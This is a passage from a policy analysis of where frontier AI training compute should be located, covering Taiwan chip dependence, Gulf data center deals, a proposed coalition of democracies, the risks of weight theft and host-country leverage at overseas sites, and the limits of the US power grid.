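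TSMC is building factories in Arizona, and President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the factories will make a meaningful difference in time, partly because of shortages of labor and water. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system also relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, so moving wafer production alone would not end dependence on Taiwan.

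American factories need Chinese supplies too. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that more than 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy comes from China, which has about 90% of the rare earths needed for semiconductors. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) calls American self-sufficiency unrealistic and recommends backup suppliers and mineral reserves instead.

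A war over Taiwan would harm almost everyone. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a conflict between the United States and China would cost the world $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global output (Insurance Journal, 2026). In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a break in the chip supply as the US economy.

Epoch AI traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Tables of this kind can reveal indirect dependence. Suppose that $100 worth of cars contains $2 of chips that the carmaker buys directly and $20 of electronic parts, and that chips make up a quarter of the parts' value. The cars then depend on $7 of chips, although the carmaker bought only $2. If a matrix A holds each industry's purchases per dollar of output, this sum covers every stage of supply:

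I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹

I stands for the final product, A for its direct inputs, A² for the inputs to those inputs, and so on. The tables must list semiconductors separately from other electronics, as they do in the OECD's *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*. Otherwise, a chip and a finished laptop count as products of the same industry. Epoch AI used its tables to model a shock to Taiwan's production and a separation of the American and Chinese supply chains.

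The result describes whole economies, and China's exposure is probably due in large part to its building a large share of the world's electronics. The United States may have more to lose in frontier training, because TSMC makes nearly all of its AI chips while China makes some of its own. The chips already in American data centers would keep running, so a blockade of a few months would leave the American lead of about seven to one intact. But American developers are planning on a fast-growing supply of new chips. If TSMC's factories stayed closed for years while Chinese ones kept producing, even at their much lower output, the lead would shrink.

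RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* found that the dependence may give China an advantage, because the United States would have no good response to a peaceful or contested takeover of Taiwan. This can be true even if China's economy would suffer more from a shock, because China could choose the moment and prepare for it, and the factories might keep supplying Chinese customers after a peaceful takeover. Chinese regulators are already considering a rule that would stop Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. The rule would make China's AI industry less dependent on Taiwan before any conflict began.

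China's greater exposure would deter an attack only if its leaders gave economic losses enough weight. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing wants unification regardless of economic benefit and wanted it long before advanced language models existed.

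## The view that training capacity should be spread among partner countries

Most of the world's training capacity is in one country. Some analysts and governments think more of it should be elsewhere, but they disagree about where. Some want the United States to build with the Persian Gulf monarchies, which have energy and money to spare. Others would rather it build in democracies. Many governments want data centers on their own soil so that they depend less on foreign providers, including American ones.

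### Partnership with the Gulf

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a 5 GW campus for AI data centers there. It would cover ten square miles and run on nuclear, solar and gas power, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, a state-backed technology company, would build the campus and operate it with American partners. OpenAI then announced Stargate UAE, its first large data center project abroad, which would use 1 GW of the campus's capacity.

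The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants chips. Malay Mail (2025) reported a draft agreement that would let it import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, possibly until 2030, with 100,000 a year for G42. At the 2.4 kilowatts per chip of Stargate Abilene in Texas, a full campus would hold:

5,000,000 kW ÷ 2.4 kW ≈ 2.1 million chips

The draft quota would therefore fill it in a little over four years.

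American companies would get a large site in a country whose government wants it built. The agreement reserves the campus's computing power for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. The UAE also promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own, according to a White House statement quoted by StratNews Global. It also promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to stop American technology from leaking to others. If the campus reaches 5 GW, Emirati money should pay for at least another 5 GW in the United States, although money alone won't shorten the wait for an American grid connection.

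Saudi Arabia has made similar deals through Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. Nvidia agreed to ship Humain 18,000 chips at first and several hundred thousand more over five years, according to *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, and Others Strike Deals with Saudi Arabia's Humain*. Humain also planned joint investments of $10 billion with AMD and $5 billion with Amazon. It hopes to have 1.9 GW of data center capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW eventually.

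The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, supports these deals, arguing that the United States needs the Gulf's energy and capital, while the Gulf needs American chips and engineers. It also wants the United States to expand its own power supply, because relying entirely on foreign partners would be too risky. It expects the Gulf to install 5–10% of the world's new AI chips over the next decade. This would make the region a third center of computing power, after the United States and China, and it would run on American technology. Data centers there could also serve customers in Africa and South Asia who might otherwise buy from Chinese companies.

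Supporters warn that if the United States refuses, the Gulf states will turn to China. Huawei opened a data center in Riyadh in 2023, and Malaysia has since become the first foreign country to use Huawei's AI servers in a national program. China cannot yet export enough advanced chips for a gigawatt site, but the institute thinks China may be able to in a few years. The institute therefore wants the United States to tie the Gulf to American technology now.

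The warning is weaker as long as China can't supply the chips, because the Gulf states have nowhere else to buy them in large numbers and the United States can ask for a lot in return. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the United States asked for too little. In July 2026 the Commerce Department let the Emirati government and certain companies buy advanced chips without a license. Just Security found that the UAE made no new security commitments in exchange and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The change also removed limits on remote access from China, because those limits were conditions of the old licenses. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which would give the US government more oversight of the company.

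The article shares two writers with the Carnegie Endowment's case for a coalition of democracies, so those two favor a rival plan. The article points out that, before the first large chip approvals, the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture of the Trump family and the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. The purchase makes it hard to tell how far American security interests shaped the terms.

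Gulf governments have some bargaining power because American AI developers need their money. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* (Fattah, El Chmouri et al.) reports that state-backed Gulf investors own stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, and that the Abu Dhabi fund MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals in July 2026. In November, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported that Gulf funds were discussing a further financing round of $20–30 billion.

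So far the Gulf has received few chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain. G42's allotment is about a third of what it had hoped to get every year, and would use about 84 MW at Abilene's ratio of power to chips. The first chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

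Khazna, the G42 company that is building the campus, expected to deliver the first 200 MW in the last quarter of 2026, about a year after Abilene reached that capacity. The rest may not be built on a single campus. After Iranian attacks on data centers in the region, Emirati planners began to redesign the project as a network of smaller, better protected sites, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026).

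It is also unclear how much training would take place at the campus. The Commerce Department described it as a platform for serving the nearly half of humanity that lives within 3,200 km, which is inference, and the announcement does not require American companies to train models there. If the companies use Abu Dhabi for inference, they could free chips in Texas or Indiana for training, and the partnership would then increase frontier training in the United States.

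### A coalition of democracies

In their paper for Carnegie, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy accept that the United States should work with the Gulf, but they would not rely on it. Their first concern is size. The six Gulf monarchies together generated just over 800 TWh of electricity in 2023, compared with 1,900 in India, 4,300 in the United States and 9,500 in China. The paper cites an estimate that AI data centers worldwide will need more than 100 GW by 2030. Running all year, they would use:

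100 GW × 8,760 hours = 876 TWh

That is more than the Gulf's whole output, but the Gulf could still host a useful share. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar plan 8–10 GW between them, which would take about a tenth of the region's electricity, according to the Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*. Even that would be a strain in some places. The Abu Dhabi campus alone could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

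Phillips-Robins and colleagues also worry about the Gulf governments' ties to China, their interest in using AI for surveillance, and the region's wars. The United States has spent heavily to bring chip production home from Taiwan, and they think it would be a mistake to move data centers to another dangerous region.

People who favor spreading training capacity among partner countries also don't think the United States can build all of it at home, because its power supply may grow too slowly for AI. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has called power the company's biggest problem.

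Local opposition may also make building harder. American developers have been fast partly because they could choose friendly states, but legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centers. The paper adds that some customers need computing power nearby, because privacy laws require it or because services such as self-driving cars can't tolerate delay. That need is a good reason to spread inference, but it has little bearing on training.

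The paper therefore proposes a loose network of democracies, with no treaty and no need to agree on every policy. Canada would contribute hydroelectric power, northern Europe wind and a cool climate, and Australia sunshine. Developers could spread their sites over several countries, so that an attack, a grid failure or a hostile local government would affect only some of their capacity. Each country's citizens would also have fewer data centers to put up with.

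On paper, a coalition of the United States, its main allies and India has plenty of electricity. Together they generate somewhat less than 12,900 TWh, nearly three times the 4,300 TWh that the United States generates alone and well ahead of China. Without India, the coalition loses much of this advantage.

But most of that electricity already has buyers, and a power plant in Germany can't supply a data center in Texas. A developer cares more about how soon an allied grid can connect a large new site. The paper's own figures on this are discouraging:

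| Place | Reported wait for a grid connection |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | Up to 10 years |
| Germany | Up to 7 years |
| United Kingdom | 5–7 years |
| Spain | 3–5 years |
| Italy | Under 3 years |
| United States | 1–3 years, but up to 7 in Northern Virginia |

The proposal's main weakness is that most of the European countries in the table take longer to connect a data center than the United States does, so a company that leaves because of American delays would have little reason to go there. Finland is an exception, because it reviews several permits at once and has built a lot of wind power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues know about the problem and want allied governments to fix their permitting and grid queues before spending money on subsidies. But American states can make the same reforms, and the United States would start from shorter waits.

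The paper's figures on capital also need qualification. European listed companies are together worth about €16 trillion, but that is the value of their shares, and most of it can't be used to build data centers. Norway's government fund is more relevant, since it can choose new investments and is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. Even so, the largest American technology companies were already planning to spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026.

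The paper's other arguments are political. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures and silence critics, as the Soviet Union did before Chernobyl, and so more likely to cause a catastrophe with AI. A comfortable lead would let democracies take more time over safety. They also expect allies to make other arrangements if the United States doesn't lead. France and the UAE are already planning a joint data center project worth more than $30 billion.

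To hold the coalition together, they suggest faster reviews of investments between members, common security standards for data centers, and export rules that favor members. The last idea resembles a rule that the Biden administration introduced and the Trump administration withdrew. Phillips-Robins advised Biden's commerce secretary on emerging technology.

The Trump administration's own coalition, Pax Silica, covers critical minerals, manufacturing, computing and data infrastructure, according to eWeek's *Qatar, UAE Join US Tech Supply Chain Initiative*. *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reports that about two dozen countries had joined by August 2026.

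Unlike the Carnegie proposal, Pax Silica requires only that members side with the United States against China, so its members include Kazakhstan and the Gulf monarchies as well as Japan, Australia and South Korea. In August the State Department prepared a letter telling 35 governments to choose between American and Chinese plans for cooperation on AI.

Pax Silica also has less influence on where data centers are built. In June the United States committed $50 million in foreign assistance to it and announced Pax Pass, a platform meant to speed up trade in goods for the AI industry, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). A single 100 MW data center in the United States would spend more than $50 million on electricity in a year.

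In November the United States, India and eight other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). It sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). Phillips-Robins and colleagues call Pax Silica a good first step, but they suspected in June that the administration would look mainly to the Gulf for data centers. A month later the administration gave the UAE easier access to chips.

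### Countries that want capacity of their own

Governments outside the United States and China have their own reasons to want data centers. A country that rents all its AI from abroad could lose access in a crisis, because of sanctions or because the provider wants the chips for something else. It can't store AI services as it can store oil. Its armed forces and intelligence agencies would depend on a foreign company and on the government that company answers to. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that if AI moves income from workers to technology companies, a country without such companies could lose much of its tax revenue.

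Buying from China would only change whom a country depends on. Malaysia chose Huawei servers and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek partly to keep control of its data. Because DeepSeek publishes its model weights, Malaysia could keep running its copy if relations with China worsened, but it would still need Huawei for more of the same chips.

The partner countries have little AI computing power so far. The European Union has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute. In June 2026, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appeared to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large AI cluster in operation.

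The governments have promised much more. Most entries below come from the Carnegie paper, and the Indian chip count comes from the Middle East Institute.

| Government | What it has promised | What it had by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each | 76 expressions of interest, but no construction |
| India | A 20-year tax holiday for foreign data center operators | About 38,000 chips in a public program |
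| France | €109 billion of investment in AI | Twelve sites with land permits and four more beside power stations |
| United Kingdom | "AI Growth Zones" with cheaper power and grid connections up to five years sooner | Waits of five to seven years for a typical grid connection |
| Australia | Faster approval for data centers that pay for renewable energy and benefit local communities | No large AI cluster known to be running |

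Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden have also offered low taxes on electricity, faster permits and investment in the grid.

Even if Europe carries out its plan in full, it will have only enough compute for one leading developer of 2025. If the five gigafactories use chips like those at Abilene, each will have about 250,000 H100-equivalents, for a total of 1.25 million. Anthropic alone was using about 1.2 million at the end of 2025, and American developers will have moved far ahead by the time the sites open. The EU announced the program in early 2025, but more than a year later the European Commission had still not issued its formal call for proposals. A developer in Texas built a site for 100,000 chips in less time than that.

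India instead offers a tax holiday that could save the operator of a 100 MW data center more than half a billion dollars, about as much as opening a year sooner would be worth. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think quicker approvals would attract the same companies at a lower cost to taxpayers. The holiday is for foreign companies that serve customers around the world, so it may bring many chips to India without giving any to Indian developers.

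The main objection to these programs is that a data center gives its host limited control if a foreign company owns it. If Microsoft builds a data center in Kenya, the Kenyan government does not gain control of the models that run there. The chips and updates come from abroad, and without the updates the models soon fall behind.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues grant most of this but still think location matters. A host government can tax the site, inspect it, require local partners and insist that certain data stay in the country. A company that has spent billions on a building is also easier to bargain with than one that sells services from another continent. They compare large hosts to OPEC's oil exporters, since taking a few percent of the world's computing power offline would hurt its users. But an oil exporter that cuts production can sell the oil later, whereas a country that shut down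 an American data center would probably not get the next generation of chips, and its existing chips would soon be out of date.

Governments therefore have to choose between speed and control. They can get computing power soonest by inviting an American hyperscaler, but the company will keep most of the control and may change its plans. Fattah and colleagues report that OpenAI has pulled back from its Stargate sites abroad, except the one in the UAE. A government gains more influence if a domestic company trains its own models in the data center. This is beginning to happen in France, where the AI developer Mistral is the main customer of a planned data center in Paris, although some of the money for that site comes from Abu Dhabi.

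## The view that frontier training should stay at home

A host government has some power over any data center on its soil. That power is one reason some countries want computing capacity of their own, and one reason some American analysts and officials want to keep the most advanced training in the United States or allow it abroad only under strict conditions.

President Trump put this view most bluntly on November 20, 2026, when he threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries and said he would stop one planned in Finland (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no details and had not yet told his own officials. His reason was that "China will take all of them" (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*), which is hard to apply to Finland,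 a NATO ally. The threat covers data centers of every kind, so it is also hard to reconcile with his administration's support for the Abu Dhabi campus.

Two Washington think tanks have made more careful versions of the case, and neither wants a complete ban.

### Where the two proposals differ

Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), wants frontier training to stay in the United States and its closest allies. Other partners would get "subfrontier" compute, meaning smaller amounts than the leading developers use. A frontier training run may produce unexpected capabilities, including military ones, and the developer's staff can use them before the public knows they exist. Egan therefore wants these runs only in countries whose governments the United States fully trusts. He would allow training abroad only if American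 power shortages persist, and then only in Australia and the United Kingdom.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) raises the question of which workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions, but does not yet answer it. Brookings plans to publish a framework for comparing the risks within nine months of the paper, or by about May 2027. The project receives some of its funding from Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centers around the world.

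The two also use different criteria for what should stay at home. Egan's are the size of the computing cluster and trust in the host. Brookings gives more weight to what the chips are used for, and counts running models for research, as well as training them, as part of frontier development. It is also warier of allies, because even close ones have their own laws and intelligence services.

### Theft

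A training run keeps the model's current weights in the chips' memory and regularly saves copies to storage, so that a failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. An engineer with access to the storage could copy the weights, and so could a hacker on another continent who had taken over an administrator's account. Brookings lists foreign intelligence services, nonstate groups and insiders as the likely thieves.

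A foreign site adds people whom the developer may be unable to vet, such as local technicians, guards, builders and equipment suppliers. The host's intelligence service can recruit or threaten them far more easily than it could workers at a site in Texas. The host may also give a third country access to the site. *AI Geoeconomics* (Collins and Bronk, 2025) gives the example of the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia, which Chinese companies built. In January 2017, technicians noticed that the servers there were unusually busy between midnight and 2 a.m., and investigators found that the servers were sending data to Shanghai. Experts later found microphones under desks and in the walls.

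Two hours can be enough to steal a large model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. Over a line that carries one gigabit per second, copying them takes:

8,000 gigabits ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

A developer can make this much harder by limiting how much data may leave the building.

Someone who steals a frontier model avoids paying for the training and the experiments behind it, and can strip out its safety restrictions. Running it for many users still takes a lot of chips, and newer models will surpass it within months. Stolen research code and notes may stay useful for longer, because they also help in building the next model.

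But developers also copy finished weights to data centers abroad that serve users. If a company trains a model in Indiana and then runs it in Abu Dhabi, a thief in Abu Dhabi can take the same file. Training at home therefore protects only unreleased models and research. To protect finished weights too, the government would have to restrict which models companies may run abroad.

Chips are harder to steal in useful numbers. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 is small enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's much larger WSE-3 would be hard to carry off. A thief who took 1,000 chips from a site with 100,000 would have 1% of its computing power, and the owner would probably notice. Renting chips is easier, and Collins and Bronk worry most about Chinese companies that reach American chips "over the wires", through a foreign operator that doesn't check who its customers are.

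An intruder may also tamper with the weights instead of stealing them. Brookings lists sabotage and covert manipulation among the risks, and either could harm everyone who later relies on the model.

### Legal access

A state has jurisdiction over what happens on its territory, so a host government can get access to a data center without breaking in. It can order the operator to hand over data, install monitoring equipment or change how the site works. If the operator refuses, the host can fine it, withdraw its license or arrest its local managers. The order may be secret, and the American parent company may be under a conflicting order from its own government.

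Allies have such powers too. Under the European Union's NIS 2 directive on cybersecurity, data center operators must register with national agencies and manage their risks more strictly, according to A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI and data center development*. They face large fines after a breach, and senior managers can be personally liable. These duties are meant to make data centers safer and don't require a company to give up model weights, but they show how much pressure a friendly government can put on an operator.

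Collins and Bronk quote Simeon Gilding, a former Australian intelligence official, on how a hostile government might use such powers. Gilding's agency asked what it could do to a telephone network if it could direct the equipment supplier, as China can under its 2017 intelligence law. It concluded that it could do a great deal and plausibly deny it, and that by then the customer would have spent too much to turn back.

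In Gilding's example, the government controls the supplier and the host is the victim. The same is true of American data centers abroad, where Washington can give orders to the owner. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 775 data centers outside the United States and concluded that having a data center on its soil does not guarantee a country's digital sovereignty if foreigners run the site. An American operator therefore reduces the host's legal power over a site but can't remove it.

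### Dependence

Before construction starts, a company can make several countries compete for the project. Once it has spent billions on a building, a grid connection and perhaps a power plant, it can't take them elsewhere. The host can then demand higher taxes, a share of the computing power, or help in a diplomatic dispute with Washington. The company will usually give way as long as meeting the demand costs less than leaving.

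Leaving a host country could be expensive. At the revenue assumed in the Carnegie model, a 1 GW site would lose nearly $2 billion for every month it stood idle. But most of the investment is in hardware, which the owner can ship home if the host allows it and would have to replace within a few years anyway. So the host's leverage depends heavily on whether the company has somewhere else to power the chips, and the host can demand more if American sites have no spare power.

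Brookings compares the danger to the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips, and calls the analogy imperfect. A large training cluster also takes a long time to replace, so the United States might feel obliged to defend the country that hosts it. But many countries can build a data center, whereas nobody else can quickly take over TSMC's work. If the Gulf had 10% of the world's AI chips and lost them all, the other 90% would keep running, while closing TSMC's factories would cut off nearly the entire supply of new AI chips.

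The comparison works better for a single company. A developer that put its only large training cluster in Abu Dhabi could lose a year or more of progress in a dispute, even if the country as a whole lost little.

### What each would allow

The risk depends on what the chips do, who operates them and which country they are in. Egan gives fairly definite answers, while Brookings has so far said only what makes a case more or less worrying.

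| Case | Egan | Brookings |
|---|---|---|
| The largest training runs, in Australia or the UK | Yes, if the United States lacks power | Undecided, and an ally's laws may still conflict with American interests |
| The largest training runs, in the Gulf | No | Undecided, with added concern about an unstable region |
| Research on frontier models | No separate rule | As sensitive as training |
| Serving users abroad, with an American operator | Yes, and the government should encourage it | Already common, and useful because it is close to users |
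| Smaller clusters with a local operator | Yes, if China can't get access | The risk depends partly on who operates the site |

Egan suggests Pine Gap as a model for Australia. The United States and Australia set up this secret facility in the outback by treaty in 1966, and the US government maintains and operates it with staff from both countries. A remote data center built to American security standards would have few neighbors, and the US government would control its operator. Australia could still end the arrangement, but it has kept Pine Gap going for sixty years.

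Neither Australia nor Britain can offer much power soon. A new site in the outback would need its own solar farms and batteries. Britain has expensive electricity and long waits for grid connections, and Egan values it more for its researchers than for its power. Egan used to work for the Australian government, which may have made Australia an easier choice.

Egan supports the Abu Dhabi campus, provided it has safeguards, but doesn't say how many chips make a site "frontier". At 5 GW, the campus would be almost five times the size of the largest AI data center operating in November 2026, so it could hold a frontier training run whatever its official purpose.

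### The proposed safeguards

The most detailed set of rules was the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025. According to Collins and Bronk, it would have required American data center companies to keep at least 50% of their computing capacity in the United States and put no more than 25% outside a group of 18 favored countries and territories, which did not include the Gulf states. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before it took effect.

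A cap of this kind limits dependence, but the capacity it allows abroad grows with the company. For a company with 12 GW, a quarter is 3 GW, roughly what the five leading developers together used for frontier training at the end of 2025. The company could move all of its frontier training to the Gulf and stay within the cap. To keep training at home, the government would need a separate limit on training abroad.

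The framework also set security requirements for exporting model weights, the first attempt to regulate them. Egan would use its security rules as a starting point for the Gulf and add several other measures:

- Operators would check who their customers are, so that Chinese companies couldn't rent the chips through a front.
- Sites would meet common standards for guards, buildings and computer security.
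- Chips would report their own location, which would make smuggling easier to detect. The technology still needs development and testing.

According to Collins and Bronk, the framework favored American operators because officials assumed these companies had better security, and because American law enforcement could reach them if that security failed. An operator can also cut off a customer, as Amazon did in 2021 when it shut down infrastructure that the Israeli company NSO had used for spyware.

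Egan also recommends confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted even while working on it. This is meant to assure foreign customers that the American provider can't read their data. The same method could in principle hide an American company's weights from the host, although a host with physical access to the hardware has more ways to attack it than a remote hacker does.

One possible safeguard for legal access is a digital embassy, a data center that the host country agrees to treat as largely under another country's law. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a framework for digital embassies. Such an agreement protects access only as far as the host is willing to honor it in a crisis. Brookings also points out that no contract can guarantee the building's safety in a war.

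### Thieves at home and rivals abroad

Critics reply that a site in the United States can be penetrated too, since hackers can attack it over the network from anywhere and foreign agents can recruit American employees. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of AI labs as a national responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes how American firms legally sell training data to Chinese labs. Chinese developers can also distill American models regardless of where those models were trained.

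This reply is right about theft, since a badly guarded site in Texas could easily be worse than a well guarded one in Australia. But it doesn't address the other two risks. Keeping training at home does remove a foreign government's legal power over the site and its leverage over the owner.

The other reply, familiar from the debate over the Gulf, is that partners who can't get American data centers will buy Chinese ones. Its supporters point to Huawei, which sold 5G telephone equipment around the world while no American company offered a competitive alternative. In late 2024 Congress authorized another $3 billion to replace the equipment, and the British company BT put its own replacement costs at about $646 million over five years, according to Egan. Collins and Bronk call the failure to compete one of the largest mistakes in American technology policy in 25 years.

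Egan thinks the warning is premature for the largest sites because China itself is still short of chips. Some analysts estimate that its hardware is at least four years behind. The United States should review its conditions as Chinese production grows.

The warning also applies much more to some restrictions than to others. A country that wants AI for its hospitals and offices needs chips for inference, and it loses little if American companies do their training in the United States. A ban on training abroad would therefore give it little reason to buy from Huawei, while a tax on every foreign data center, as Trump proposed, would give it a good reason. Even so, governments may resent a limit that barely affects them. Poland, Israel and India all objected to their place in the Biden framework, and Egan thinks that appearing to lose sovereignty may have done as much damage as the limits themselves.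 Ten days after Trump's announcement, *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026) called for global partnerships instead.

Keeping training at home also requires enough domestic sites. Daly and Cooper report that the day before Trump spoke, the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, though the House still had to approve it. But anger over data centers and electricity prices had just helped elect a wave of Democrats who promised to clamp down on them.

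## How far electricity limits the American buildout

Data centers' demand for power is growing 19% a year and the grid 2%, according to the insurance broker Howden (Arshad 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*). The gap was manageable while data centers were small and the grid had spare capacity, but in much of the United States that capacity is nearly gone.

### From request to power

A developer starts by asking the local utility for a connection. The utility or the regional grid operator simulates the grid in its busiest hours with the data center added. If a line or substation would overload, engineers estimate the cost of upgrades, and the developer decides whether to go on. Once the developer and the utility sign an agreement, the utility orders the equipment and starts building. Power plants go through a similar process in a separate queue. Their delays affect data centers too, because a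 region short of generation can't take on much new demand.

*Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) gives figures on waits in the power plant queue. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) gives figures on waits for equipment, and was produced for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry. Horton (2026), a former official in the British government's energy department, gives longer waits for equipment in *AI is going to run out of power*.

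| Step | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Studies and agreement for a power plant | 34 months (median for agreements signed in 2023) | Works in Progress |
| Whole process for a power plant | 55 months in 2023, up from under 20 in 2005 | Works in Progress |
| Grid connection for a data center | 1–3 years, but up to 7 in Northern Virginia | Carnegie paper |
| Transformer for a new power plant | 3–4 years, up from about 18 months | Ontiveros and colleagues |
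| High-voltage transformers in general | 5 years or more | Horton |
| Large gas turbine | 3–4 years, or more than 5 | Ontiveros and colleagues; Horton |
| New transmission line | More than 10 years on average | Anthropic |

A developer can order a transformer during the studies, so adding up the rows would overstate the total. But the promised dates also slip. Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise a site 500 MW in 2027 and later change the date to 2029, because transformers and circuit breakers won't arrive any sooner. The utility often pays no penalty, even if the developer has put up large financial guarantees.

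Much of the queue consists of projects that nobody will build. Requests cost little, so developers submit the same project to several utilities and see who answers first. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 GW, and 68% of them came from developers who didn't control any land for the site (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025, *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*). When a project drops out, engineers may have to redo the studies of the projects behind it, because those studies included upgrades that nobody will now pay for. Works in Progress gives the example of a wind farm whose upgrade bill rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after it was already running.

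The obstacles differ by region. PJM, the country's largest grid, stretches from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. It has the slowest queue for connecting new power plants, but the queue is no longer its main problem. About 57 GW of projects there have finished their studies, and many still don't get built. Since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects that already had signed agreements, mostly because they couldn't get permits, equipment or financing.

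Texas has the fastest queue for power plants. Its grid operator, ERCOT, lets a new plant start before all the upgrades are finished, provided the plant cuts its output when the lines are full. Data centers have had a harder time. By October 2025, those waiting to connect to ERCOT had a combined demand of 143.5 GW, far more than the grid has ever supplied at once. Pandey and colleagues found that just over 1 GW had won approval in the previous twelve months.

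In the Midwest, the grid operator MISO had about 125 GW of generation and storage waiting to connect to the grid, in queue cycles heading for delays. In November 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, approved a plan to speed up the interconnection studies, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*.

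### Whether generation or connections are short

Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers and lacks only the means to deliver it. In 2024, 42% of generating capacity in ERCOT, the main Texas grid, was idle half the time. Ontiveros and colleagues, however, think generation itself is a major bottleneck, because grid operators must plan for the hours when demand is highest.

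Ontiveros and colleagues start with the capacity that an operator can count on when shortages are most likely. A new solar farm adds little, since all solar farms in a region stop producing at about the same time in the evening. Four-hour batteries help with short shortages, but once a region has many of them, the main remaining risk is a shortage that outlasts them. The United States is on course to add more than 20 GW of solar and more than 20 GW of batteries a year, but less than 10 GW of gas in each of 2026 and 2027. After discounting for reliability, they count barely 15 GW of new firm capacity a year, rising to 20 GW or more by the end of the decade.

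They then subtract peak demand and the reserve that operators keep for breakdowns to find the room left for new data centers, which they expect to fall below zero in 2027. PJM is already short of capacity. In its auction for the year starting in mid-2027, it secured about 134.5 GW of firm capacity, 6.5 GW less than it needed to meet its reserve target.

The two accounts are compatible because idle power plants could run many more chips in most hours, but almost no plants are idle in the busiest hours. A data center that needs full power all year therefore faces a shortage of generation, while one that can do without the grid for a few dozen hours a year mainly needs a connection.

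The predicted shortage also depends on data centers that don't exist yet. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that demand from data centers added $6.5 billion to the same auction's $16.4 billion cost. About $6.2 billion of that came from forecast demand, according to *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026). PJM now screens requests for duplicates. If many of the planned data centers are never built, the shortfall could disappear, but consumers will already have paid for the extra capacity.

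### Gas at the site

The most popular way to avoid the wait is to build a gas power plant next to the data center. SemiAnalysis counted 75 GW of binding orders for behind-the-meter equipment for AI by September 2026, including about 20 GW ordered in the second quarter. Far less capacity is running, and Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, expected such plants to power about 3 GW of chips and servers in the United States by the end of 2026.

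At the end of 2025, Pandey and colleagues gave these costs and delivery times:

| Equipment | Cost per kilowatt | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines derived from jet engines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months |
| Small industrial turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months |
| Piston engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | A few weeks to install once delivered |

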